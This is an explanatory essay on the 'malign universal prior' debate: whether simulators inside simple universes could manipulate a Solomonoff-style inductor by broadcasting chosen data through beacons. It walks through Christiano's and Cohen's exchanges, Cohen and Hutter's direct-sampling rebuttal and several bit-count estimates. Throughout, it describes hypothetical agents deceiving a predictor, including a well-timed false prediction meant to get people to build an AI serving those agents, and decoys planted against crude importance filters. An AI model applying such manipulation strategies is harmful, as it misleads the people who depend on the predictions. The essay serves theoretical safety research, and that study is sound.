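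The symmetry breaks if some ordinary users are naive. The same participant suggested that the process that produces minds elsewhere, perhaps something like evolution, might fill large parts of reality with powerful agents who accept the prior's predictions without asking who shaped them. Many humans might count as naive, since they would probably obey simulators they believed would otherwise harm them. Simulators would target only those who could do something of large consequence and were clever enough to think of the possibility of such simulators, but not clever enough to ignore blackmail. That may be a narrow class. But a policy of deceiving only naive users would make sense even if every sophisticated civilisation adopted it, because it would not expose any of them to deception, provided they could tell who is naive.

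Users with a different decision theory could also break the symmetry. Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its actions cause, which gives it no reason to manipulate strangers in other universes. In the comments under Wyeth's post, Wyeth and a commenter disagreed about whether such an agent could itself be manipulated. Wyeth thought that it would deal only with the universe it believed it was in, and that experience should correct a mistaken belief. The commenter replied that if the agent concludes that 99.9% of its copies live in simulations whose owners reward obedience, obeying causes the best results. Wyeth answered that a broken promise would expose the simulators, though a threat might stay credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the threat was real. The commenter replied that the agent may already have handed over its power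 by the time a promise is broken. If the commenter is right, these agents are ideal targets, since they can be deceived but will never retaliate.

Finally, the civilisations may not be equally vulnerable. Another commenter under Wyeth's post pointed out that some universes are simpler than others, and that some civilisations will build universal machines that make their own universe look more complex than it is. Simulators whose universe is much simpler than their rivals' have much less to fear if every civilisation tries to manipulate the prior. They might still refrain if they reasoned as though they did not know which universe was theirs, but they do know, and nostalgebraist's argument gives them no clear reason to ignore that knowledge.

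## The dispute over cameras and beacons

Simulators with enough computing power, a motive and a bargain with their rivals still need a way to control what their program prints. In 2016 Christiano thought that this was hardly a problem. Cohen disagreed, and in 2021 the two argued about it at length in the comments under Cohen's response. In the ledger's terms, the dispute was over whether *o*, the bits needed for an output rule that the simulators control, is smaller than *l*, the bits needed to find one camera on Earth. Christiano used the word "beacon" for anything that simulators build for an output rule to read, and thought that a beacon would be much easier to find than a camera.

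### An output that nobody inside can see

Cohen describes a machine with a finite number of internal states and several tapes. The input tape supplies coin flips. The machine can write and rewrite symbols on its work tapes, and it can write on its output tape but never read it. At each step, a table determines the machine's next move, its next state and what, if anything, it prints, based on its current state and the symbols in front of it. Cohen's prior gives the machines with $n$ states a combined weight of $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$, divided equally among them, so a machine with few states tends to have more weight than one with many.

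A simulated universe and its inhabitants exist on the work tapes. Since nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, no experiment can show the inhabitants what the machine prints. They could discover all their laws of physics and still know nothing about the machine's output instructions. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, another of equal weight, with the same physics, prints a 0. Cohen concluded that no place in the universe is more suitable for sending messages than any other. Simulators who broadcast from a "simple" location would be acting on a superstition, and specifying a civilisation whose superstitions happened to be correct would take many extra bits.

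A commenter under X4vier's 2018 post had a similar doubt. Conditioning leaves only the simulators who happened to guess the right universe, random events and output location. They had no observations to guide these guesses, so the commenter couldn't see how their intelligence helped.

Cohen allowed that the inhabitants have one piece of evidence, their own existence. If they assume they exist because someone is running their machine to predict a data stream, they can infer that its output has matched that stream so far. But this doesn't make manipulation easier. If the output came from a simple part of their universe, a much simpler machine could have produced it, and theirs would have little weight. They should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complicated features of their world, such as its society, which a few eccentrics who care about the universal prior could not reshape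 by themselves. The best action Cohen could think of for such an eccentric was to live virtuously, in case someone was watching and concluded that virtue is beneficial.

The inhabitants would also have a reason not to change anything. They would expect their simulation to end as soon as its output was wrong, and few of them would support ending their world for one chance to mislead a stranger. Cohen later guessed that 31 of every 32 civilisations that try to influence their output would be doing so to survive.

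Christiano rejected the assumption behind this because nobody is running these machines, so nobody can switch them off. He was also considering output rules that have not yet printed anything, because a rule that had been printing all along and happened to match somebody's camera seemed much less likely. The direct hypothesis also prints nothing until someone builds the camera.

### Guessing among 3<sup>80</sup> possibilities

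Cohen gave an example to show how little the inhabitants know. Suppose their machine has ten states, two work tapes and an input tape, and each tape holds only zeros and ones. The machine can read $2^3 = 8$ combinations of symbols in each state, so its table has 80 output instructions. Each instruction is to print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing, which gives

$$3^{80} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{38} \approx 2^{127}$$

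possible sets of output instructions, all equally likely as far as the inhabitants can tell. They may have discovered that state 7 organises most of what happens in their world, but this tells them nothing about whether the machine prints anything in state 7.

Intelligence cannot improve these odds. Let $P(r)$ be the probability that the true output rule is $r$, and $G(r)$ the probability that the inhabitants act on the guess that it is $r$. Then

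$$\sum_r P(r)\log_2 G(r) \le -H(P)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of $P$, a measure of how uncertain the rule is. In Cohen's example the entropy is 127 bits. On average, then, the inhabitants' guess puts them at least 127 bits behind where they would be if they knew the rule, and further behind if they are wrong about the probabilities. Cohen called this an impossibility result.

Christiano accepted the mathematics but didn't think it affected the argument. The simulators only have to do better than the camera, which is also an arbitrary thing for a program to read, rather than beat the distribution over output rules. None of the $3^{80}$ rules in Cohen's example prints the data from a camera. A rule that did so would need many more states, and each new state would add eight output instructions, or 12.7 bits, before counting the rest of its table. The 127-bit penalty therefore favours the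 direct hypothesis only if a program can find the camera with fewer bits.

The inhabitants don't have to guess the whole rule either. Suppose 20 of the 80 situations in the table never arise naturally, but the inhabitants can produce any of them with an extreme experiment. They choose one to stand for 0 and another for 1, and avoid the other 18. Their message gets through if the machine prints nothing in the 60 ordinary situations and the right symbols in the two chosen ones. This fixes only 62 of the 80 instructions, so the penalty is about 98 bits instead of 127. But the number 20 is invented. In a very small machine, every situation might arise all the time, and the inhabitants would then have no such channel unless the output rule added states of its own.

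### What happens to the wrong guesses

Cohen then asked about simulators whose only goal is for the next bit to be a 1. Cohen argued that if every rule has an equally likely twin with the zeros and ones exchanged, these simulators have no reason to prefer one action to another.

Christiano answered with an example. Suppose the inductor's camera has recorded the sequence 010…011, and the simulators want the inductor to expect a 1 next. They send this sequence, followed by a 1, as a stream of extremely energetic photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the output rule reads the frequencies the other way round, the program prints 101…1000, which doesn't match the recording, so the program loses all its weight. A wrong guess about the code can't make the program print the recorded sequence followed by a 0. The programs that survive the conditioning are ones for which the simulators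 guessed the code correctly.

The exchange of zeros and ones halves the simulators' weight, because only one of each pair of rules works for them. Christiano pointed out that it also halves the weight of the direct hypothesis, since the rules for reading the camera come in such pairs too. The exchange therefore doesn't change the relative weight of the two hypotheses.

Cohen asked what would happen if the simulators did not know what their machine had already printed. Christiano replied that the simulators live in infinitely many machines, which have the same physics but different output rules, and that they want some of those machines to print the chosen sequence but don't care about any particular one. Cohen agreed that they live in all of them, but thought it was equivalent, and easier, to let the simulators ask which machine is really theirs and how likely it is to print what they want.

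Thinking in those terms led Cohen to concede that the inhabitants know something about the output, because a simple rule is more likely than a complicated one. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, they make their machine more likely to print that string. Cohen therefore withdrew the claim that the inhabitants were completely ignorant, but still thought that they had "extremely limited and imprecise" control.

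### Christiano's breakout story

Christiano tried to clarify the 2016 post with a story in 2021, in which simulated beings take their simple physics as a clue that somebody's universal prior contains them. The simulators in the story are our distant descendants. They find that their universe is equivalent to a Turing machine with perhaps 22 states, and they know from simulating huge numbers of other civilisations that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior with something equivalent to Turing machines.

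Our descendants then study how a program containing their universe could produce output. They can't influence most of these output rules, often because the rule has already printed an enormous number of bits. They concentrate on rules that print only under conditions that have never occurred naturally, or that start extremely late. They might perform experiments at energies that nature never reached, in case this puts the machine into a state in which it prints a bit. They might write the message in clumps of matter the size of stars, or send it towards infinity with unprecedented energy. They might control a field at one point that corresponds to an important cell of the machine, or build vast numbers of cameras. When two rules require conflicting actions, our descendants choose between them with probabilities proportional to the rules' weights.

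They never find out whether any of this has worked. Their guess about any one rule is probably wrong, but Christiano compared this to a randomly chosen program, which probably doesn't print the pixels from your camera either. The important question is which of these unlikely possibilities has more weight.

Christiano supposed that, of all the output rules that could be added to a given physics, a fraction $2^{-1000}$ read one particular camera and a fraction $2^{-600}$ read the most energetic events in the universe. If simulators can control those events, their output rule is 400 bits shorter than the camera's. Christiano chose both numbers arbitrarily but was confident that the simulators' rule would be shorter. Rules that read a camera are a subset of the rules that an embedded civilisation can control, and the camera's makers were not trying to make it easy for a program to find.

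### A hard drive in the Game of Life

Suppose the Game of Life is our physics, and the inductor's data are on a hard drive on Earth. Each bit on the drive is the magnetisation of a small patch of metal, which is a complicated pattern of a great many cells, and the whole pattern moves across the grid at high speed. To read the data, a program has to follow the drive, recognise the patches and distinguish the two directions of magnetisation. This requires many more states than an instruction like "print a 0 whenever a cell has three live neighbours", which couldn't read the drive.

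A civilisation that knows its physics is the Game of Life can make the same data easier for a program to find. It can make copies, and Christiano thought that for many output rules the chance of reading the data would rise in proportion to the number of copies. On that assumption, a quadrillion copies are about 50 bits easier to find than one. With much more engineering, the civilisation can make a single cell switch on and off to spell out the data, so a program only has to watch that cell. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates that a rule of this kind, which reads one cell at regular intervals, takes at most 2 bytes, or 16 bits, provided that the cell itself takes almost no information to specify.

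The civilisation can also choose a good location. Christiano argued that if the universe began with a few live cells in an otherwise empty grid, more programs would read from the region containing those cells than from any distant one. The grid is infinite and the programs' weights have a finite sum, so the weight on a region must shrink towards zero as the region gets further away. This answers Cohen's claim that no place is more likely to be read than any other, which is correct when the machine's states are fixed and the only unknown is what it prints in each situation. Once the output rule can add states, locations that take fewer added states to find have more weight, and inhabitants who know their physics can work out which ones they are. Cohen acknowledged that some output rules would add fewer states than others.

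As Christiano admitted, the example is unrealistic, because a prior based on Turing machines is unlikely to favour the Game of Life and our physics is nothing like the Game of Life. But Christiano thought that a realistic example would favour the beacon even more. He challenged Cohen to describe a plausible rule for reading a camera that was at least as simple as any rule that a sophisticated civilisation could control, but Cohen never did.

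Vanessa Kosoy made a related point about bridge rules in a review of Xu's post. A bridge rule is the part of a hypothesis that connects a model of the world to one observer's experience. Simulators can put an observer's experience into the simplest microscopic features of their universe that they control, so their hypothesis needs a shorter bridge rule than the true hypothesis does. Kosoy thought this gave the simulators an astronomical advantage over any reasoner that looks for simple explanations of its own observations and is clever enough to think of the simulators, even if it does not use the universal prior. Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, does not use bridge rules. Christiano agreed that this would remove one of the simulators' advantages, but did not agree that it would solve the problem.

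### Late arrivals in a crowded universe

Christiano granted that the camera has the advantages of appearing earlier in history and in a world where less is going on. A rule like "find an interesting structure and read from it" is more likely to find a camera on a young planet than one particular structure in a universe that a civilisation has been filling for billions of years.

The camera's earlier date may save very few bits. Specifying an arbitrary moment among the first $2^{90}$ ticks of a universe's clock takes 90 bits. The $2^{100}$th tick is about a thousand times later, but specifying it takes far fewer bits because its number can be written as "two to the power of a hundred". The camera's makers switched it on when it suited them, while simulators can wait for a moment that is easy to describe.

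Crowding seems more serious. If a universe contains a thousand times as many interesting structures, a rule that picks one at random needs ten more bits to find any particular one. Simulators can offset this by building more beacons, because their influence depends on the share of structures that carry their message. Christiano tentatively concluded that they would have an overwhelming advantage if they devoted a larger fraction of their universe and its history to beacons than the inductor's civilisation devotes to cameras. He knew of almost nothing that pointed the other way.

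The 2018 commenter suspected more generally that most ways of giving simulators more computing power also make it harder for them to find their output channel, and wondered whether there was a theorem to that effect. Nobody in the exchange proved one. Such a theorem would weaken Christiano's reply to the objection about computing requirements, because that reply relies on the inhabitants of very large universes.

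### Channels out of reach or too fast to control

Even simulators who know which output rules are simplest may be unable to control them. Xu discusses two forms of this objection, "inaccessible channels" and "speedy channels".

No signal from us can ever reach most of our universe, so we may be unable to influence the output of most simple ways of reading it. Timing is also a problem. In the Game of Life, a very simple output rule reads one cell from the first tick onwards, but life appears much later, after the rule has already printed a long string that nobody chose.

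X4vier raised a version of this in 2018, and Christiano replied that the direct hypothesis has the same problem, as it does with the start time. X4vier accepted this, but had understood the original argument to need a much smaller penalty for the simulators than for the camera. In the breakout story, the simulators' penalty is smaller because they can pick the simplest channel within their reach, while the camera is wherever its makers happened to put it.

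A commenter on Mikulik's clarification suggested an output rule that monitors one location and starts printing only after a short pattern appears there that is unlikely to arise by chance. The inhabitants could then think for as long as they liked before producing the pattern. They would still have to guess the location and the pattern. The program would need extra bits to describe the pattern, but it would not need to specify a start time.

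The speed objection concerns rules that take readings very often. In the Game of Life, it is simple to read a cell at every tick. The inhabitants could presumably simulate the Earth, but not fast enough to produce a new bit of camera data every tick. Xu replies that they could finish the simulation first, store the results and broadcast them later at full speed. This works only if a machine can set the cell to any chosen value at every tick, which the laws of their universe may not allow. In our universe, the speed of light might rule out arbitrary control of some channels.

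Simulators would then use the simplest channel they can control, which makes *o* larger but does not rule out a beacon. The size of the increase depends on the physics, and the examples in the debate don't settle it. Xu's figure of 2 bytes, for instance, leaves out any extra bits needed to avoid cells that the simulators can't control.

### Reasonable agents and coin flips

Cohen objected to the simulators deciding at random whether to take part, and complained more generally that the story kept replacing sensible behaviour with random choices. The simulators also guess their output rule and act as though they knew the guess was true. Christiano counted only a few bits for such steps. Cohen thought that together they left the simulators' pursuit of their goals with little or no role in the story.

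Cohen compared the simulators to a gambler with two slot machines, one that always pays 0.9 and one that is equally likely to pay 0 or 1. A sensible gambler chooses the first machine instead of flipping a coin, deciding that the second must pay 1 and playing it. Acting on a randomly chosen hypothesis can be useful when the results will show whether it was right, but the inhabitants never learn what their machine prints.

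Christiano replied that simulators who want influence will choose whatever strategy gives them the most. Since guessing at random is one of their options, they should do at least as well as random guessers. If they understand their situation well, they can do better by concentrating on the best set of channels. He couldn't see how a strategy that gave them no influence could be the sensible one.

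Unlike the simulators, a gambler at the slot machines bears the full loss from a wrong guess. When the simulators guess wrong about an output rule, their program prints something that doesn't match the camera, and the inductor discards the program. This uses some resources, but their influence depends on how the weight of their correct guesses compares with the weight of the other surviving programs. A guess with one chance in $2^{98}$ of being right can therefore be worth acting on if reading the camera takes hundreds of bits more. However, the civilisation has to think of itself as living in all the machines that contain it. Inhabitants who believe that they live in one machine, and who care only about what it does, will see a project that is almost certain to fail.

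### Where the exchange stopped

Cohen argued that comparing beacons with cameras was the wrong comparison, and did not take up Christiano's challenge. Simulators who have found a channel still have to pick the right stream to copy. This step is *r* in the ledger, and Cohen took *r* to be the length of the direct hypothesis minus the anthropic update.

With Christiano's own numbers, 600 bits for the beacon and 1,000 for the camera, the outcome depends heavily on *r*. This comparison leaves out the other terms. If the simulators choose among streams roughly as the prior would, with an anthropic update of 30 bits, then *r* is 970 and their total is 1,570 bits. They lose by 570 bits, even though their output rule is much shorter than the camera's. If *r* is only 100, their total is 700 bits and they win by 300.

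Christiano thought *r* was small. Simulators can look at a simulation of the Earth, see who is making important predictions and copy the data. They don't need to describe the drive's location in the language of fundamental physics, so *r* is the logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence. With 100 bits, they could choose evenly among about $10^{30}$ streams. This is a strong reply if important streams are rare enough for the simulators to list, or at least to sample without favouring those that are simple to describe. Cohen did not dispute that the simulators could aim well. But a program might sample important streams in the same way without any simulators, and the last part of the exchange was about whether that program would be simpler.

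By then Cohen was willing to estimate how many bits the simulators would need to find and use a controllable output channel. The best guess was initially 40 bits, with a range from 18 to 150. Christiano then suggested a program that searches many possible worlds for patterns that civilisations have made to be found. Cohen agreed that this could save a significant number of bits and lowered the estimate to 25, with a range from 15 to 60. Such a program would still have to combine the messages from different beacons, or choose among them, and turn a physical pattern into a string of bits.

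Christiano thought it extremely likely that beacons would be easier to specify than important data streams. Cohen's first impression was that the two were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The thread ends with Cohen asking Christiano why the difference should be so much larger.

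## The rival hypothesis that leaves the simulators out

A simulator program produces a civilisation, which then chooses an important data stream and broadcasts a copy of it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a simpler program could choose an important stream without producing a civilisation, so nobody inside it would be trying to deceive the inductor.

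The paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, and Vasco Grilo had posted a link to a preprint of the same title in April 2024. It is about imitation learners, AI systems that learn to predict what a human would do, and it tries to rebut six arguments, including Christiano's. Cohen had already put a version of the idea to Christiano in 2021, and a commenter under Mikulik's clarification had come close to it in 2018.

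### Christiano's argument in eight steps

Cohen and Hutter call Christiano's argument the "Cartesian Demon Argument", after Descartes' worry that a demon might be staging everything he saw. Their eight-step version applies it to a predictor of human behaviour instead of a camera. The beings who broadcast the data choose it partly at random, so some hit on the right data by luck. A well-timed mistake could then lead people to build an AI that serves the beings' interests. "Intelligent beings promoting their interests" is a simple concept, so Occam's razor should favour this explanation. A predictor that gives this explanation significant weight will reproduce the mistake.

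Cohen and Hutter accept that this hypothesis is coherent but doubt that it has much weight. They say most of its complexity comes from the luck, which is *r* in the ledger. Christiano's simulators reduce *r* by choosing only among streams from what the paper calls important and exploitable worlds, where a false prediction would benefit them. But if they can sample from a distribution over such worlds, a program might sample from that distribution without the simulators.

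### Three explanations of the same data

The paper compares three explanations of a dataset of human actions, and they apply equally well to the camera. The table gives the length of each in the ledger's notation, where *d* is the number of bits needed to define "important and exploitable".

| Explanation | What the program has to specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hypothesis | How the Earth works, and where on it the data come from | *p* + *l* |
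| Direct-sampling hypothesis | What makes a world important and exploitable, and which stream from such a world this is | *d* + *r* |
| Simulator hypothesis | A universe whose inhabitants broadcast such streams, and which stream they chose | *q* + *o* + *a* + *r* |

A direct-sampling program might work by trial and error. It reads some coin flips as a description of a universe, runs that universe and looks for somebody using a universal prior to make an important decision. If it finds nobody, it discards the universe and draws another. It also needs a rule for when to give up on a universe, since some run forever without producing an inductor. When it finds such a decision, it prints the data the inductor is receiving, and keeps printing as the simulated world unfolds. This takes an enormous amount of computation, but the universal prior does not penalize programs for running time.

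If the simulators draw from the same distribution, *r* is the same for both hypotheses and drops out of the comparison. The simulators lose to direct sampling whenever

$$d < q + o + a$$

Even if the simulators outweigh the direct hypothesis, they can still be outweighed by a program that picks out the target as well as they do without needing a universe, a beacon or a motive.

Suppose, for example, that the anthropic update is 35 bits, in the middle of the range that Xu's guesses imply. Then *r* is *p* + *l* − 35. The table shows how the three hypotheses would share the weight for two invented pairs of values, ignoring everything else in the prior.

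| *d* | *q* + *o* + *a* | Direct hypothesis | Direct sampling | Simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 0.1% | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| 33 | 25 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.5% |

In the first row, the simulators would hold 97% of the weight if the direct hypothesis were their only rival, but adding direct sampling reduces their share to 3%. In the second row, adding it makes almost no difference. Direct sampling can protect the inductor only if *d* is smaller than both *q* + *o* + *a* and the anthropic update. If *d* exceeds the update, the direct sampling program is longer than the direct hypothesis and has little effect.

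Even a 3% share may be too much. In an earlier exchange with Christiano about a design for an AI system, Cohen guessed that simulators with a combined tenth or even a fiftieth of the weight could take over our world. By that standard, direct sampling needs a lead of about six bits. But a 3% share can move a predicted probability by at most three percentage points, so it is dangerous mainly in decisions that depend on small probabilities.

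Cohen and Hutter don't estimate *d* or any of the other terms. They claim that direct sampling is much simpler, and support this mainly with doubts about *a*. They argue that intelligent beings would not inevitably broadcast to strangers, and would also have to be "immune to concerns of futility, unverifiability, and expense". Christiano's reply about reluctance applies here too. If one civilisation in a thousand has this immunity, *a* is only ten bits. But ten bits matter more here than in the original comparison, because the hundreds of bits in *p* and *l* have dropped out.

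### The cost of locating the data

Cohen and Hutter also say that Christiano made a mistake in an early passage of the 2016 post, which was meant to build intuition. He wrote there that the direct hypothesis needs enough bits to locate the camera "that there is room for improvement", and he presented the simulators as the improvement. Cohen and Hutter object that he overlooked the same difficulty for the simulators. When the simulators sample an important world, they must also sample a location within it, and they are just as unlikely to pick the right one.

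The criticism of the passage is fair, because a reader who counts *l* against only the direct hypothesis will greatly overestimate the simulators' advantage. But Cohen and Hutter go too far when they call the passage "entirely beside the point". The simulators do locate the camera in fewer bits than the direct hypothesis does. The difference is the anthropic update, which is only about 35 bits in the example above, rather than the whole of *l*.

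When Cohen proposed in 2021 to cancel the camera's location from both sides, Christiano at first objected that *r* was only the bits needed to choose among the simulators' targets, and that it was awkward to treat this small number as the difference between two enormous ones. Cohen replied that a short list of targets doesn't help the simulators on average. Suppose they shorten the list by a factor of 128, which saves 7 bits. Our camera then has a 99% chance of not being on it. If simulators in different worlds make different lists, about 1% of the lists include our camera, and counting only those adds the 7 bits back.

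Christiano then wrote that the two were "probably on the same page", and added that the simulators can sample from the same distribution over important predictions as the program that leaves them out. If a controllable output channel is more probable than the instruction to sample an important prediction, simulators control every important prediction. Otherwise they control at most a tiny fraction, unless the two probabilities are very close. The result is therefore about the same for every important stream, so having a camera that is unusually easy or hard to find doesn't help an inductor.

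Cohen and Hutter think Christiano conceded the point about location in this thread, though they say they have struggled to get clarity in later conversations. The thread mostly supports their reading. Christiano's remaining disagreement was about whether direct sampling is the simpler program.

### The demon at home

Cohen and Hutter argue that if the simulator hypothesis were simpler than direct sampling, we should believe it about our own world too, and conclude that something like a Cartesian demon has been feeding us a lifetime of observations. They expect readers to find this absurd and to infer that the simulator hypothesis isn't simpler.

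This is a weaker argument than it looks, because Christiano's simulators have no reason to deceive most people. They copy streams that feed important decisions made with a universal prior, and few people's experience is of that kind. The conclusion would reach further if Kosoy is right that simulators have an advantage with any clever reasoner who prefers simple explanations. But Christiano began the 2016 post by predicting that the universal prior would give "really weird" results, so a strange conclusion is not an embarrassment for the argument in the way that Cohen and Hutter suppose. (Whether somebody who reached it would be making a mistake is a separate dispute.)

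### How many bits "important" takes

Christiano argued in a 2016 post that there was little room for competing hypotheses, since the simulators might take only a few tens of bits to specify and any competitor would also have to make the anthropic update. Cohen replied in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that a program can make the update without evolving any life, because an idea simple enough for Christiano to describe should be simple enough to program.

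Christiano's description was in English, though, for readers who already knew what a decision is and what it means for something to matter. Without that knowledge built in, a program has to identify, from the raw states of an arbitrary universe, a reasoner that is consulting a universal prior on a question where a great deal depends on the answer. It must then extract the reasoner's data as a string of bits. To do all this in thirty bits, the program would have to be shorter than four letters of ordinary computer text.

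The simulators' own motives determine what they count as important. As Christiano told X4vier in 2018, they "can focus on important decisions without having to specify what that means". Beings who want influence will look for places where they can have it, and they can spend a billion years refining their criteria. None of that thinking appears in the program's text. Christiano agreed that the best honest model of the data is probably also something like "find important strings that someone is trying to predict", but that model would have to express this in very few bits, while the simulators would use more or less the best possible version without making the program longer.

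The commenter under Mikulik's clarification had tried to avoid the definition. The commenter argued that if many people find it useful to predict a string, there should be a simple reason, and that reason should give a natural way to compute the string without agents. Processes that take many bits to describe are rare, so predicting them is seldom useful. Christiano disagreed, arguing that a camera that a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other spot on Earth, only more important. This seems right about cameras. He added that if one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, simulators save about 50 bits by knowing which ones are, and the simplicity of the string gives no comparable saving. But he granted that "the entire game is in the constants", and that picking out important strings directly might take fewer bits after all.

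### A prior inside itself

Part of *d* is a description of the prior itself, since a direct-sampling program has to draw universes from it. Christiano thought this alone would usually take far more bits than the simulators do. Describing a programming language within itself requires an interpreter, a program that runs other programs in that language. Christiano said that even simple interpreters of this kind are much more complicated than the simplest universes that can be written in the same language.

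How much this matters depends on the universal machine. The Python in Xu's joke has a built-in command that runs text as code, and on a machine with a similar command the interpreter would add almost nothing to the program's length. On a bare Turing machine, the programmer would have to build the interpreter from individual states.

Cohen agreed that simulating one machine on another adds overhead, but thought that the simulators face it too. Advanced life can exist only in universes with the machinery for universal computation, or something close to it. Universes that organise themselves into simple computations should therefore be at least as common as those that organise themselves into simple life, and Cohen considered the anthropic update a simple computation.

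The first half of this is plausible, but a universe that can run any computation need not run this one. In a universe without life, the right program must arise by chance or from the starting conditions, whereas a civilisation that wants influence has a reason to write it. Cohen could fairly answer that civilisations write it only sometimes. In 2021 Cohen reduced the disagreement to whether the updated prior is more simply described as the universal prior restricted to important strings, or as "that thing consequentialists sometimes output", and remarked that the word "sometimes" would take bits to specify.

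Cohen and Christiano had already disagreed about this in their earlier exchange over the AI design. Cohen expected the simulators' methods for gaining weight to be elegant, so he thought their real competitor would be a hypothesis that used the same methods without the simulators. Christiano saw no reason why the anthropic update, or the weighting by importance, should have a simpler form than the simplest physics that gives rise to life. They attributed the disagreement to different intuitions.

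### Cruder definitions

A direct-sampling program can work with a crude definition of importance. If the definition lets in 1,024 times as many streams as it should, and still includes the camera, *r* goes up by ten bits. The crude definition is still better than the exact one if it is more than ten bits shorter. A definition that let in everything would give no anthropic update, and the program would have no advantage over the direct hypothesis. Direct sampling therefore succeeds if some definition, even a rough one, saves more bits than it takes to write and does so more efficiently than the simulators.

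In 2021 Cohen estimated that a program that makes the anthropic update directly would take 30 bits, with a range from 18 to 100. At 100 bits, the program would take more than the 35 bits it saves, so it would lose even to the direct hypothesis. Cohen called these rough guesses that might change after an hour's thought.

Christiano found it implausible that a rule for sampling streams worth manipulating could be simpler than every rule simulators could exploit. Simulators could use a program that looks for the most frequent sequence or the highest-energy experiments, and neither needs a concept of value. Cohen pointed out, while correcting an error in his own argument, that a narrower category isn't always harder to describe. "Prime numbers" is probably a simpler description than "numbers with fewer than six factors", although every prime belongs to the second category. So beacons aren't necessarily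 easier to specify than important cameras just because there are more of them. But Christiano's examples don't rely on that inference, since "the highest-energy event" looks like a simpler description than "an important decision", whichever is more common.

Crude definitions are also open to manipulation by simulators, which exact ones may not be. The direct-sampling program searches through universes, some of which contain simulators. If it looks for, say, the stream that the largest computer is trying to predict, simulators could build a very large computer and feed it the camera's data with a false ending. The program would then be one more output rule under their control. A definition good enough to reject such decoys would presumably be longer.

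### Important to whom

The inequality $d < q + o + a$ assumes that the simulators and the direct-sampling program draw from the same distribution. In a 2016 passage that nostalgebraist quotes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano has the simulators weight each target by "something like their importance to us" and by how much of the inductor's prior goes to the simulators' own universe and channel. Cohen and Hutter say that a program could sample directly from whatever distribution the simulators use. But a program that reproduced Christiano's distribution exactly would have to describe the simulators' values and universe, and would probably save very little by leaving out the simulators themselves.

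A program that uses a more neutral notion of importance draws from a different distribution, which may give the camera more or less weight. Differences in values probably don't change that weight much, because different simulators care about different streams. Cohen's argument about short lists applies here, since whatever some simulators save by specialising is offset by fewer of them specialising in our camera.

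The argument doesn't work for the choice of universal machine. Suppose that one inductor in a million uses a machine like ours. The simulators with weight in our prior are those with a short program on our machine, and they have every reason to target those inductors. Doing so saves them 20 bits, and nothing offsets this saving, because nearly all the simulators who matter to us specialise in the same way. A program that samples important streams without regard to the machine doesn't get this saving, so its *r* is 20 bits larger than theirs.

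Cohen had no strong view on how much the simulators gain from this, but thought that a direct program could build in the right prior without much complication. Christiano had argued in 2018 that such a program would have to refer to whatever prior people in the sampled world use, because spelling one out would take too many bits, given how many languages there are to choose from. The program would then need a way to check that their prior resembles the one it is running on. This check is worth including only if it takes fewer than 20 bits. Otherwise, direct sampling starts 20 bits behind, which would erase a lead like the five bits in the first row of the earlier table.

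## Counting the bits on each side

Cohen and Hutter put no numbers on the terms they compare. Two others have estimated most of these terms: Xu in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and later Charlie Steiner in an August 2022 post that *Malign Prior Arguments* lists as "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Both were guessing, and Steiner calls the estimates wild, but even rough numbers show which terms could decide the comparison and which are too small to matter.

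### Pigeons and holes

Steiner was sceptical at first because, for any universal machine, there seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do the manipulating. The reviewer who complained that Xu's post never counts the simulators' universes had the same doubt and pointed to a discussion there with the commenter Veedrac. The reviewer also wanted a count of the people who make decisions with the prior among programs shorter than some length, but nobody had attempted either count.

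There are at most $2^n$ programs of length $n$, so short programs are scarce. The inhabitants of one simple universe can still target a great many inductors, but they must divide their program's weight among them. Suppose a universe of simulators and its output rule take 100 bits, and the simulators spread their broadcasts evenly over $2^{400}$ inductors. Each inductor then faces a simulator hypothesis of 500 bits. If the direct hypothesis for each inductor takes 520 bits, the simulator hypothesis is 20 bits shorter and gets more weight in every case. If the simulators target $2^{430}$ inductors instead, each simulator hypothesis takes 530 bits, which is 10 bits longer than the direct hypothesis, so it gets less weight.

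Comparing the totals gives the same answer. In the first case, the direct hypotheses of all the targets have a combined weight of $2^{400} \times 2^{-520} = 2^{-120}$, which is less than the simulators' $2^{-100}$. In the second case, the combined weight is $2^{-90}$, which is more. So the simulators can outweigh their targets' direct hypotheses, on average, only if their total weight is greater than that of all those hypotheses combined. This restates the earlier condition, because the total weight of the streams worth copying determines the anthropic update. The counting objection is therefore a good reason to ask for numbers, but it doesn't show by itself that the direct hypotheses outweigh the simulators.

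The reviewer added that people who can use the universal prior must live in universes that allow huge computations, as must the simulators, so both groups might live in the same program. In that case *p* and *q* would be the same bits, and the comparison would be between reading an inductor's data where they are and reading a copy that somebody else in the same universe has put somewhere easier to read.

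### Sixteen bytes for a universe

Xu estimates the bits on the simulators' side with the Game of Life, using results from code golf, in which programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task.

| Part of the program | Xu's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 bytes | A 6-byte solution said to contain about 4 bytes of information |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | Any pattern in a box of 8 by 8 cells |
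| Output rule | 2 bytes | One cell read at regular intervals |

The parts add up to 14 bytes. Xu rounds this to "maybe 16", or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits) for a universe with simulators in it.

The figure in the first line is low because Xu deliberately uses the shortest program available. Solutions in other languages take 32, 39 or 96 bytes, but simulators can concentrate on inductors whose machine gives their universe a short program. One reader noticed that the link to the 6-byte solution led to a 32-byte program. Using 32 bytes instead of 6 would bring the total to 42 bytes, or 336 bits.

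The estimate for the starting pattern is the least certain. Xu notes that ten live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and that twelve are enough for one that copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game, but neither pattern is anything like a civilisation. An 8-by-8 box allows $2^{64}$ patterns, and nobody knows whether any of them leads to intelligent life. A program could instead fill the grid with random bits and wait for life to appear. This would save the 8 bytes needed to specify the pattern, but no region would stand out as the starting point, so simulators would have one less landmark for a beacon.

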